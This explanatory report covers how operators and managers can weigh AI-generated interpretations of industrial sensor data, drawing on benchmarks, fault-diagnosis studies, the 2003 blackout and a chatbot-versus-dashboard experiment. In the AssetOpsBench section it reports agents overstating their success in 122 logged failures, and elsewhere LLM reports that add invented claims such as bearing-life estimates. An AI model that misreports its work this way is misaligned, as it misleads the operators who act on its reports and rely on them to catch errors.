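# How operators should rely on AI-generated interpretations of industrial and environmental data

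## From sensor readings to a written interpretation

Industrial and environmental monitoring is the continuous measurement of machines, processes and surroundings, for example the vibration of a pump, the voltage on a power line or the methane above a gas field. It produces far more data than people can read. According to *Leveraging Temporal Fusion Transformers and Domain-Specific LLMs for Real-World Industrial Sensor Forecasting* (Ben Yosef, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, a modern process plant has tens of thousands of sensors, and one machine for personal-care products generates 5,000 samples every 33 milliseconds, or about 13 billion a day.

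For decades, plants have used alarms, which sound when a reading crosses a fixed limit, and dashboards, which display charts, tables and indicators for users to read and filter themselves. AI systems now do part of this reading by summarising data, diagnosing faults, forecasting trouble and recommending what to do. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to produce written answers, can put the results into ordinary sentences. An interpretation is any statement an AI system makes about what monitoring data mean. Two groups act on interpretations: operators, who watch and control a process or issue warnings in real time, and managers, who make decisions from operational data without controlling the process directly. Neither group can redo the analysis behind every sentence, so they have to choose which sentences to check. Knowing how the AI system produces those sentences helps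 them choose.

### One pump, from sensor to reader

A pump's shaft may turn in a rolling bearing, a row of steel balls between an inner and an outer ring. When a pit forms in the outer ring, each ball that rolls over it makes a small knock. Engineers can calculate the knocking rate in advance from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed. For one test bearing at 1,500 revolutions a minute, *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 76.32 knocks a second for a defect in the outer ring and 123.68 for one in the inner ring.

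A sensor on the bearing housing picks up the knocks as vibration, and the signal can be bad even at this stage. *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (Li, Yuan and Wang, 2026) describes a wind-turbine gearbox whose vibration signal was severely distorted on all 31 days of a month. The diagnostic software found no fault. Reporting only "no gearbox fault detected" would have been accurate but useless. The researchers, who work for the Chinese company Mingyang Smart Energy, had included a separate test of signal quality, which marked the result as unreliable.

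The plant stores the readings in a historian, a database of time-stamped process values. When the clocks change, an hour of local timestamps repeats in autumn and an hour is missing in spring. Ben Yosef avoided this by converting everything to universal time. An interpretation based on unconverted data can place a vibration peak an hour away from the maintenance log entry that explains it.

Someone then cleans the data. The natural-gas plant in Ben Yosef's thesis recorded 31 sensors every minute for three and a half years, and 555,661 of the entries, just under 1%, were words ("Comm Fail", "Bad", "I/O Timeout") instead of numbers. A forecasting model cannot use words, so Ben Yosef replaced each one with the valid reading just before or after it. This is a common method, and with so few gaps it probably does little harm on average. But the gaps cluster (two thirds of them fell in 2022), and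 when a sensor loses contact for an afternoon, the cleaned data shows a perfectly steady line, much like one a healthy pump can produce under constant load.

Averaging permanently removes detail. Li and colleagues' software condensed a month of vibration records from a turbine's main bearing into one paragraph, which reported fault indications on 22 of 30 valid days, never more than six days in a row. ChatGPT, the LLM in their demonstration, received only that paragraph. Because it included no wind speeds or loads, nobody relying on it could tell whether the eight days without fault indications were simply days with little wind.

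Next, a detection or forecasting model searches the data for a pattern. Chen and colleagues' detection model takes 1,024 vibration samples, which can span as little as 16 milliseconds, and outputs a fault type with a confidence score. Occasionally it gives the wrong fault type with a score above 99%. A forecasting model can become outdated. Ben Yosef trained one on twelve weeks from the summer of 2023 and ran the case study on a day in June 2025. The forecast would have looked just as precise even if the plant had changed in between.

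The LLM turns the model's output into prose and can add claims that the output doesn't support. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 10 to 12% of reports contained unsupported claims even though the LLM was instructed not to make them. Further training on example reports cut the share to 2%. Some of these claims were invented estimates of how long the bearing would last, a number a maintenance planner would act on.

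The reader is the final step, and can turn "no fault detected" into "the pump is fine" without any help from the machine.

### Four kinds of interpretation

Suppose an operator receives this invented message: "Vibration has risen by 20% since Monday because the outer ring of the bearing is pitted; the bearing will fail within three weeks, so replace it on Friday." This sentence contains four interpretations, which differ greatly in how far anyone can verify them. Verification means checking an interpretation against raw data, an independent measurement, an inspection or the later outcome.

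The rise of 20% is a description of the data, so anyone with access to the raw data can verify it at once. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026), for example, presents a question-answering system for industrial maintenance. When asked for a machine's average vibration over a certain 24 hours, the system answers 39.26 and lists the data file, the row, the variable and the number of readings behind the average (22). A reader can recompute the average in a minute or two, which checks the arithmetic but not whether the sensor worked.

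The claim that the ring is pitted is a diagnosis, a statement of why something happened. To settle whether it is right, someone has to open the bearing or take a measurement that does not depend on the model, because rereading the same data is not enough. The knock rate offers a partial check. The system of Chen and colleagues outputs an estimated knock rate along with each fault type, and the engineer compares the estimate with the calculated rate. In one sample the two were 74.63 and 76.32 knocks a second, close enough to support an outer-ring fault. The calculated rate is independent of the AI, but the estimate comes from the same neural network as the diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues concede that an ambiguous signal may distort both. A conventional frequency analysis of a recording a few seconds long would be a stronger check.

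Some diagnoses have no agreed right answer. The owner of the plant Ben Yosef studied did not fully understand why one measured value kept exceeding its limit, so there was no reference answer for scoring the LLM's root-cause analysis. Instead, an engineer from the plant judged six versions of the report. This shows whether an expert found the reasoning plausible but does not verify it.

"Will fail within three weeks" is a forecast, so it can in principle be checked against the outcome. Many forecasts give a range. Ben Yosef's model gives a P10, a P50 and a P90, the values below which the true figure should fall with a probability of 10, 50 and 90%. In an example from the thesis, these are 2.38, 3.08 and 3.78. A true value of 3.9 would not necessarily mean the forecast was bad, because one outcome in ten should lie above the P90. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether that proportion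 holds. This agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true is called calibration. Forecasts are even harder to check when people act on them. If the operator cuts the flow because the model predicts an exceedance, and no exceedance follows, either the cut worked or the forecast was wrong.

A recommendation is advice about what to do, such as "Replace the bearing on Friday." LLMs now produce recommendations in some detail. In *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (Harbola, 2025), Google's Gemini model receives bearing frequencies as text and returns immediate actions, inspection checklists, parts lists and timelines. People can rarely verify such advice, because nobody tries the alternative. If the plant replaces the bearing on Friday and the pump runs for another year, no one learns how long the old bearing would have lasted. Cutting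 the old bearing open would test the diagnosis but provide little evidence about the timing.

Ben Yosef went further than most to test a recommendation. A simulator tried 4,853 possible cuts in flow. The smallest it found that kept the predicted value under the limit was a cut of 600 units, spread over two of the plant's seven parallel processing lines. But the simulator was the forecasting model run again with altered inputs, so if the model misjudged how the plant responds to flow, the simulation repeated the mistake. The plant's engineer, who liked the smaller cuts, wrote of an earlier version that they "cannot easily judge the accuracy of the prediction". Operators also have little time to act, because the forecast reaches only 12 minutes ahead, and the forecast, simulation and report together took 4 minutes and 43 seconds on the historical case.

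### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong interpretation when a check or the operator's own judgement would have exposed the error. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis that no available check could have exposed is unlucky rather than over-reliant. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an interpretation that is right. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Other causes include haste and missing data.

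Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on nuclear safety review, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong automated advice, for instance by replacing a sound bearing. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. According to Stein, this happens because people take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, when the system may just be unable to detect the problem. Adding more people may not help. Stein cites an experiment in which teams noticed unflagged irregularities no more often than individuals did.

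The best-documented case of large-scale omission came two decades before LLMs. On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in North America without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes the afternoon minute by minute in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

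Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. It had no alarm for its own failure, so alarms stopped appearing on the consoles without warning. The rest of the control system went on collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. Operators could have scanned the displays by hand, but none of them knew the alarms had failed. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. The backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling with their pens fixed at the last valid measurement, drawing the same flat line that data cleaning can produce, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage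 Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers were down because the servers had paged them automatically. They restarted the main one at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and considered the job done. Alarms were still not coming in, but the staff did not check with the control room. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. An operator did not tell the computer staff about the missing alarms until 15:42. By 15:46, even deliberately cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron may have been too late to prevent the cascade, which began when one more line was lost at 16:06.

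Silent software was only one cause of the Northeast blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force names the computer failures and the tree contacts together as the most important causes, and the regional grid coordinator's own analysis software was out of action for most of the afternoon. Still, the operators made a clear error of omission. Control room operators treat "no alarm" as a description, meaning that nothing important has changed. For an hour and a half that description was false, and the data that contradicted it was in the same system.

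### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can verify everything, and an operator who tried would have no time left to operate. A little arithmetic helps to sort the checks worth making from the rest. Let p be the probability that an interpretation is wrong, d the probability that the check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss that the reader avoids by finding it, and c the cost of the check. Without a check the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the reader pays c for certain and still suffers L when the interpretation is wrong and the check misses it, an expected p × (1 − d) × L. The check pays for itself when the saving exceeds the cost:

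p × d × L > c

Suppose the diagnosis is a pitted outer ring, but the shaft is actually misaligned, so a new bearing would soon fail too. The numbers below are invented.

| | Compare the knock rate with the calculated one | Stop the pump and open the bearing |
|---|---|---|
| p, probability that the diagnosis is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| d, probability that the check reveals it | 50% | 95% |
| L, loss avoided | $40,000 | $40,000 |
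| p × d × L | $1,000 | $1,900 |
| c, cost of the check | $50 | $5,000 |
| Worth making? | Yes | No |
| Worth making once p exceeds | 0.25% | about 13% |

The cheap check is the better choice even though it misses half the errors. Its result also helps operators decide whether to do the expensive one, because it changes p. On the larger of two public datasets that Chen and colleagues used for this test, 0.03% of fault diagnoses were wrong when the estimated knock rate was within 5 knocks per second of the calculated rate, and 15.31% were wrong when the gap exceeded 20. With those rates in the right-hand column, opening the bearing is worth little more than $10 in the first case and about $5,800 in the second. Operators should therefore send someone to the pump when the gap is large, but they should not discard the diagnosis, since about 85% of the diagnoses with a large gap were correct. The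 simple rule omits the risk that a check wrongly overturns a sound interpretation. Where that is likely and costly, the expected damage should be added to c.

Even d is hard to estimate. A gap above 20 caught 205 of 230 errors on that dataset but only 7 of 15 on the other. d also depends as much on the person checking as on the method. Stein asks of AI-assisted review, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?", and warns that people who use an aid that is right 95% of the time learn to look less carefully. An inattentive check takes nearly as long as a careful one and finds fewer errors.

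Managers can usually estimate the loss from an error (L) and the cost of checking (c) from repair bills and wages, but they usually don't know the probability that the text is wrong (p). The model's confidence score is not an estimate of p, because even a well-calibrated score covers only the model's own step. For example, if each of the six steps before the reader (sensor, storage, cleaning, averaging, model, LLM) independently went wrong in 1% of cases, nearly 6% of the texts would contain an error, whatever score the model attached.

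Error rates from published tests do not carry over easily to a working plant, because the share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. In Chen and colleagues' larger dataset, about 60% of the samples received a fault diagnosis, far more than in any working plant. Suppose instead that one sample in 1,000 comes from a faulty bearing, and that a detector catches every fault but also flags 1% of healthy samples. About ten of every eleven alarms would then be false.

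A plant could measure its own p by recording how its interpretations turned out, but most of that record would be missing. Recommendations have no outcome to compare them with, acting on a forecast interferes with testing it, and people rarely inspect a pump the system has reported nothing about. A plant that checks only suspicious reports learns the error rate for those reports alone. To measure p, there is a case for also checking some reports at random and some equipment the system has not reported on, even when the rule would not justify the individual check.

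Some checks are so quick that operators don't need to estimate whether they are worth the time. For example, FirstEnergy's computer staff could have called the control room at 15:08 on the day of the blackout, which would have taken a minute.

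## How accurately language models interpret equipment data

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on p, the probability that an interpretation is wrong. Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, give a first estimate of p for LLMs. The best published scores on the benchmarks below range from 56% to 83%, which would put p between 17% and 44%. At those rates, even opening the bearing in the pump example would pay for itself. Routine reports probably contain fewer errors, because benchmarks tend to use hard questions. Current models probably also do better, since none of these scores comes from a model released in 2026.

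### What the model receives

An LLM cannot read a sensor directly. Someone has to convert the readings into a form it accepts, and every form loses some information.

The simplest method is to paste the numbers into the prompt as text. *From Recognition to Understanding* (2026) describes a typical format, which gives each variable's name followed by a list of its values. This preserves every digit, but the amount of text a model can accept is limited. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) used a version of GPT-4 that held 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or about 12 pages. If one reading takes three tokens, data from the 31 sensors in Ben Yosef's gas plant would fill that space in under an hour and a half. Newer models accept far more text, but a vibration sensor can produce tens of thousands of readings a second, so someone still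 has to choose which readings to include.

A line chart makes the shape of a series easy to see but its exact values hard to read. *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) measured this trade-off on 4,125 problems from 14 fields. GPT-5-mini recognised patterns more accurately from charts (78.7%) than from numbers (72.2%), but on problems that required a calculation, its accuracy dropped from 65.2% with numbers to 54.5% with charts. Sharper images did not help, as accuracy was best at 100 pixels per inch and fell at 200 and 400. Giving GPT-5-mini both forms barely raised its overall score, which was 46.6% with numbers, 46.0% with charts and 46.9% with both, even though the two forms led to correct answers on different problems. An exact figure that an LLM has read off a chart therefore deserves some distrust.

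Computed statistics, such as the average, the trend and the number of outliers, take up little space, but they omit whatever nobody thought to compute. The wind turbine summary, for example, left out the wind speed. When Yu and colleagues added statistics to the prompts, GPT-5's score rose by only 0.6 percentage points overall, but by 14 points on problems that required applying a stated rule to the data, and plants have many such rules.

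A few specialised models convert the time series into their own internal representation instead of text or images. They scored between 31% and 36% on TSRBench, about as well as general models of similar size. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and Nan, 2026) found that such models do much worse than general-purpose LLMs when the subject area changes.

Finally, an LLM can work as an agent that runs an analysis program, reads the result and then decides what to run next. The complete data stay in the files and the program does the arithmetic. The main weakness is that the agent may choose the wrong analysis or data, which is hard to notice because a correct average for the wrong pump looks the same as one for the right pump. In *TraceBench*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) found that agents relied mainly on printed numbers and made little use of the charts they could have drawn.

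### Reading a series of measurements

Yu and colleagues divide their problems into perception, reasoning, prediction and decision-making, which correspond roughly to description, diagnosis, forecast and recommendation. The table compares GPT-5, which had the highest overall score in January 2026 (55.6%), with Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. GPT-5 received numbers and charts, while Qwen3-1.7B received only numbers.

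| Kind of interpretation | Task | GPT-5 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Recognise a pattern | 84.9% | 45.8% |
| Description | Locate or classify an anomaly | 61.2% | 38.0% |
| Diagnosis | Infer what kind of process produced the data | 38.9% | 18.3% |
| Diagnosis | Identify the event behind a change | 93.3% | 48.7% |
| Forecast | Choose the correct future values | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| Forecast | Predict a future event | 78.1% | 67.8% |
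| Recommendation | Choose an action from patterns and context | 31.9% | 31.3% |
| Recommendation | Calculate which procedure works best | 34.3% | 24.7% |

GPT-5 is far better than the tiny model at description and diagnosis, but about the same at predicting future values and choosing an action from context. Across the models tested, larger ones are better at perception and reasoning but not at prediction. This is a good reason to leave numerical forecasts to a forecasting model, as Ben Yosef did, and to use the LLM to write about them. The 93.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because in that task the model is also given data from after the event, which an operator doesn't have in the middle of an incident.

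GPT-5 scored 55.6% at a low reasoning setting. It could probably have scored higher at a high setting, which raised GPT-5-mini from 46.9% to 54.1%. Published scores also lag behind the models. *Twice Upon a Time* (2026), a paper from October, still lists the January scores of 39.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 42.0% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Other tests from 2026 had similar results. In April, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues used healthcare, finance and weather data in *TimeSeriesExamAgent* and called the performance of LLMs "limited". In February, Yin and colleagues found that LLMs handle the overall course of a time series better than its local details. This weakness matters for maintenance because an early fault may show up only as a brief spike.

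TraceBench, published in August 2026, comes closer to fault diagnosis. Bendinelli and colleagues simulated three simple mechanical systems, one of them a bouncing ball, and in some runs changed a single property partway through, such as gravity or the ball's mass. An agent had to say which property had changed, if any. Because the simulator made the change, the right answer is certain, which is rare with real faults. A written description of the system helped the agents substantially, so a plant that gives an LLM sensor data without explaining the equipment is probably getting much worse answers than it could. The agents generally did worse when they had to write a reusable script than when they answered case by case. This is a drawback for operators because an engineer can inspect a script and run it again later.

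The researchers also tried to remove cases in which the cause could not be determined from the data. Once the ball lies still, for example, a heavier ball and stronger gravity increase the force on the ground in the same way. Real equipment also has pairs of faults that produce the same data, and the only correct diagnosis is then that it could be either one.

### Knowing which sensor reveals which fault

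Diagnosis also requires knowledge of the equipment. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested this knowledge without sensor data. The IBM researchers used tables from international standards to generate 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten types of machine, such as which sensor best reveals a given fault in a turbine. In June 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 60.4% on the 2,667 questions that had only one correct answer.

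That is about as good as the human experts, three reliability engineers who averaged 60.2% on a sample of 80 questions. The engineers agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the "errors" are probably points on which competent people differ.

The models' answers were also fragile, which should worry operators more. When the researchers reordered and relabelled the options and had another LLM reword the questions, without changing the facts asked about, the score of o1 fell to 44.2% and that of Llama 4 Scout fell from 54.0% to 24.1%. Part of the drop comes from the format, because the prompt did not say how many options to pick and o1 often picked a wrong option alongside the right one (in 23.6% of the reworded questions, up from 11.2%). The drop may also be avoidable, since *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) reports stable results on the same kind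 of rewording with more structured prompts. Operators can run a similar check by asking the same question twice in different words. Conflicting answers show that at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

Constantinides and colleagues also extended the questions to ten options, and o1's score fell to 5.74%. Guessing one option at random would score 10%, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the result. On average, o1 picked 3.72 options and included the correct one 41% of the time, compared with about 37% for picking that many at random. Four OpenAI models of different ability all scored between 5.62% and 5.74%. Such similar scores suggest a problem with the test, so the 5.74% should not count as evidence about o1's knowledge of machines.

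Accuracy also depends on the machine. On the original questions, o1 scored 71% for electric generators but only 44% for electric motors. Access to Wikipedia and research papers did not reliably close such gaps, and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 55.8% to 48.4% when it could search them. In a separate trial, an LLM recommended five sensors for predicting bearing failures in an air compressor. The best of the five had a correlation of only 0.05 with the failures, while another sensor in the same dataset reached 0.36. The LLM did better at choosing sensors to predict a wind turbine's energy output, where its first suggestion was nearly the best available.

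### Answering a maintenance engineer's questions

In practice, an LLM has to find the data it needs to answer a question, and *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents under that condition. This second IBM benchmark has 141 tasks about equipment such as the four chillers and two air-handling units of a real data centre, with 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 maintenance orders. One task is to forecast Chiller 9's energy use for a particular week. The power readings from the preceding days are all zero because the chiller was off, so the agent passes if it responds that the data do not allow a forecast and fails if it returns a plausible number.

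A supervising LLM can call on four specialised agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and maintenance orders. OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a model from April 2025, completed 65% of the tasks when it chose each step after seeing the result of the last, and 38% when it had to plan all steps in advance. The gap makes sense for tasks like Chiller 9, where the zeros only appear after the agent has fetched the data. Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66% after the researchers let the specialised agents ask the supervisor about unclear instructions.

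Patel and colleagues collected failures from logs of 881 runs that existing lists did not cover. The agent claimed to have done more than it had in 122 cases, about a quarter of these failures, and did not recover properly from an error in 160 cases. Overstated success is particularly bad for a reader, because reports of failed and successful analyses then look the same. A log of the programs the agent ran and the results they returned would expose many such cases.

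The scores are somewhat unreliable because Llama 4 Maverick graded the answers, including its own. The researchers chose it because it agreed with human experts better than gpt-4.1 did, but a one-point lead over gpt-4.1 in the scores isn't meaningful under these conditions. Results on other equipment vary far more. The completion rate was 27% on 15 tasks about compressor faults in a metro train, and nearly perfect on 42 tasks from a system already in production. Operators of unusual machines should expect a rate closer to 27% until their own records show otherwise.

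A good score on known tasks may not carry over to new ones, even within the same benchmark. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a competition in which all teams used the same LLM, LLaMA-3-70B, and improved the software around it. In the part that tested carrying out a given plan, the 13 teams' scores on 11 public tasks had no detectable relation to their scores on 11 hidden ones (a rank correlation of −0.13). The leader on the public tasks fell from 73% to 45% on the hidden ones, and two teams rose from 45% to 64%. Each task was worth about nine percentage points, so luck explains part of this. A vendor's demonstration on a handful of examples is similarly weak evidence of how a system will perform on other tasks.

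The largest reported improvement came from having the LLM query a database instead of handling the data itself. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) traces many failures on AssetOpsBench to data handling, such as miscounted events, invented equipment numbers and fabricated readings. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put the data into a database of linked records, so the LLM only had to translate each question into a query and the database did the counting. In May 2026 they reported scores of 82 to 83% on 139 of the tasks, against 65% for the original setup, with models of the same generation.

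The study comes from the company that developed the database, so an independent replication would be welcome. The paper also reports 99% for a version without an LLM, but the researchers wrote its rules for the benchmark's types of question, and 53 of its 139 answers did not come from the data. The 82 to 83% score is more believable, partly because its failures are understandable. On tasks that involve several agents, the score stayed at 40%, mostly because these tasks require forecasting or anomaly detection, which a database query cannot do.

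### Letting a physics program make the diagnosis

A database can count maintenance orders, but diagnosing a fault takes a different kind of program. One option is an LLM with extra training on a single type of equipment. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) cites a study in which this approach achieved near-perfect accuracy on heating and air-conditioning systems. But a plant may have very few recorded examples of the faults its operators fear most. The main alternative is to have a program compute the diagnosis from physical equations, which do not need examples of every fault, and to use the LLM only to explain it.

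Dave and colleagues built such a system at Argonne National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy. They connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program developed there, and tried it on a facility that circulates liquid sodium. One of its components is a heat exchanger, in which hot sodium warms cold sodium. If no heat escapes, whatever the hot side loses must arrive on the cold side. In simplified form, the following difference should be zero:

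r = F_hot × c × (T_hot,in − T_hot,out) − F_cold × c × (T_cold,out − T_cold,in)

F is the mass flow, c the heat capacity of sodium and T the temperature. Engineers call r a residual. Normal sensor noise keeps r slightly away from zero, so PRO-AID reacts only to statistically significant deviations.

For the test, the facility's operators added 10 °C to the output of the thermometer at the hot outlet. The sodium was no hotter than before, but the first half of the formula came out too small. PRO-AID calculates several residuals from different combinations of sensors, and in some of them it replaces a measured value with one derived from the other sensors. About a minute after the change, residuals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 became significant. Residual 4 did not, presumably because it does not use the altered thermometer. Of the faults on PRO-AID's list, only a fault in that thermometer produces this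 pattern.

GPT-4 then receives the sensor data, the residuals, the list of possible faults and the finished diagnosis, and the operator can ask it questions. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, it answered that they would have triggered different residuals. An operator can check this answer against PRO-AID's output.

The design prevents the LLM from making up a cause, which is the most dangerous kind of invention. The cause comes from the equations, and the plant can print it unchanged next to the LLM's text. That text can still contain inventions, as the bearing reports of Chen and colleagues did, and Dave and colleagues do not say how often GPT-4 added any. They demonstrate the design on one artificial fault, without accuracy scores or a comparison with GPT-4 working alone, so the experiment adds little to the strong argument for the design.

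### Errors that remain

A physics program can recognise a bad sensor only if other measurements contradict it. In the Argonne test, other sensors around the heat exchanger contradicted the faulty reading. If a plant measures a quantity with a single sensor and no equation links it to anything else, the program will use a wrong reading in its diagnosis without detecting the error. Derived values do not solve this problem, because they are wrong whenever a sensor they are calculated from is wrong.

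The program can also diagnose only the faults that someone has built into it. The thermometers on the Argonne heat exchanger sit on the outside of the pipes, under insulation. If the insulation at the hot outlet came loose, the thermometer there would correctly measure a cooler pipe surface, while the sodium inside stayed as hot as before. The residuals could then look much as they would if the thermometer had failed. Unless loose insulation is on its list of faults, the program would then diagnose a failed thermometer, and GPT-4 would explain this wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

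The third problem is misleading wording, which appears even in Argonne's short demonstration. When the operator asks about a single sensor, GPT-4 interprets a set of statistics itself. It concluded that the manipulated thermometer might have a fault because the average and spread of its readings were rising. It described the same two trends in a healthy thermometer, added that the readings were "becoming less consistent over time", and concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were right, but an operator who read only the reasons could not have told the two sensors apart, and might well have sent someone to replace the healthy one.

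Omissions are harder to spot. The diagnosis was F6, and GPT-4's answer about the other faults listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9. An operator can't tell from the answer whether F5 doesn't exist or GPT-4 left it out.

Later systems again give the LLM a role in diagnosis. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), which also uses a nuclear example, sends some questions to diagnostic programs and has the LLM answer others using plant information in the prompt. The protection against invented causes therefore depends on how each question is handled. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* has an LLM build the diagnostic model itself from engineering documents. This saves experts a great deal of work, but if the LLM misreads which pump feeds which cooler, later diagnoses will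 be based on that mistake and still look like calculated results.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's database carries a similar risk. When it has no entry for a type of machine, their LLM adds the likely failure modes, and later queries return them like any other record. They sensibly label these entries as LLM-derived, but the label helps the operator only if it also appears in the report.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, announced in 2026 that they would test such a combination for power grid operators. According to AZoM, a science news site, this "neuro-symbolic" AI combines machine learning and generative AI with specialist knowledge and reasoning, in this case about the physics of electricity. After the 2003 blackout, the laboratory led a project to install precise measuring devices across the grid, and operators now receive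 data from thousands of them. The partners want to help operators decide, for example, where to shut off power during a wildfire, and will try out scenarios in the laboratory's control centre.

These plans have not yet produced results. The announcement also describes training the tool on the physics, which is weaker than Argonne's design. An LLM that has learned how electricity flows can still name a cause that the measurements rule out, unless a separate program calculates the flows and rejects that cause.

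## Factory managers using a chatbot or a dashboard

Benchmarks score an LLM's answers, but not whether factory managers believe those answers or what they then decide. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of such decisions in an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. In the experiment, 64 managers used a chatbot and 70 used a dashboard with the same data. The chatbot group found all three tasks easier than the dashboard group did, but their answers were reliably better only on the simplest one.

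### One factory, two tools

The researchers generated a year of machine data for a fictional factory so they could calculate the right answers themselves. The data imitated the ranges and daily patterns of real machines and ended at 11:00 on 5 November 2025 for every manager.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *Towards an LLM-based Intelligent Assistant for Industry 5.0* (Figliè, Turchi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, which the researchers built with Zerynth, an Italian company that sells monitoring systems to factories. The LLM receives the manager's question, the last ten messages and a list of functions it can call. If the manager asks how long a welding machine sat idle in March, the LLM picks the function for historical data and fills in the machine and the dates. A program fetches the records, and the LLM uses them to write the answer. The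 researchers warn that the LLM may make up an answer without calling the function. Three experts tried this version, and one of their complaints was that they were unsure where its data came from.

The dashboard had charts, tables and filters modelled on Zerynth's product, but only the views that the tasks required, so it was probably easier to use than most real dashboards, where finding the right screen can take much of the effort. One of the researchers holds a senior position at Zerynth. The company sells dashboards and helped develop the chatbot, so it is hard to say which result would benefit it more.

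### The tasks and the scoring

All managers did the same three tasks in the same order, with time limits of three, six and ten minutes.

- **The May question.** On which day in May did the factory consume the most?
- **The idle-machine task.** The company wants to fit one cutting machine with an automatic power-down to save energy. Given how long each machine sat idle in September and October and how much energy it used while idle, which machine should it be, and which is the second choice?
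- **The crew task.** A maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew each have half a day. Which machine should each crew work on, if all three machines must come from different families?

The researchers calculated the complexity of each task in advance. They counted the pieces of information that each step required and added two points whenever one step depended on another. The scores were 3 for the May question, 9 for the idle-machine task and 31 for the crew task.

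The accuracy scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit, so 0.9 does not mean that 90% of managers were right. For the May question, the researchers ranked all days by consumption. For the idle-machine task, they rated each machine by this formula:

impact = (idle time + idle energy) / 2

Both quantities are rescaled so that the lowest machine gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The first choice counts for 60% of the score and the second for 40%.

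The crew task needed more judgement. The researchers ranked the machines separately for each crew, using weights that the managers never saw. For maintenance, lost availability and downtime count 40% each, the alarm rate 15% and utilisation 5%. Each chosen machine then gets a value u between 0 (last in the ranking) and 1 (first), and the three values are combined:

score = 0.75 × average u + 0.25 × lowest u

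A sensible manager whose priorities differ from those in the scoring model could lose points. Figliè and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their accuracy figures as agreement with the model, since other reasonable solutions may exist.

### Accuracy, effort and time

The table shows averages for each group. The dashboard workload figures are calculated from the published averages for the chatbot group and for all managers.

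| | May question | Idle machine | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chatbot | 0.933 | 0.866 | 0.470 |
| Accuracy, dashboard | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.502 |
| Workload (0–100), chatbot | 14 | 23 | 40 |
| Workload (0–100), dashboard | 34 | 34 | 51 |
| Time, chatbot | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Time, dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |

Only the accuracy gap on the May question is statistically reliable. It is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.134. The intervals for the other two tasks include zero, so the dashboard's small lead on the crew task may be chance. (The paper's discussion section denies a reliable difference on any single task, which contradicts its own results for the May question.)

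On the crew task, both groups scored little better than they would have by picking machines at random. Three random machines would have an average u of about 0.5, and the lowest of the three would average about 0.25, so the formula would give 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.44. Blank answers counted as zero, so the managers who did answer scored somewhat higher than the group averages. Even so, the task is poor evidence for either tool. A newer model that writes and runs its own analysis programs could probably compute every indicator for every machine, but it would still have to guess the weights.

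Mental workload is the effort a task demands of a person's limited attention and memory. The researchers measured it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The workload score is the average of the six ratings. The chatbot's advantage was 20 points on the May question and about 11 on the other two tasks, where it was still reliable. The questionnaire records how hard the work felt, and low effort is not always a good sign, because reading an answer and passing it on is easy whether or not the answer is right.

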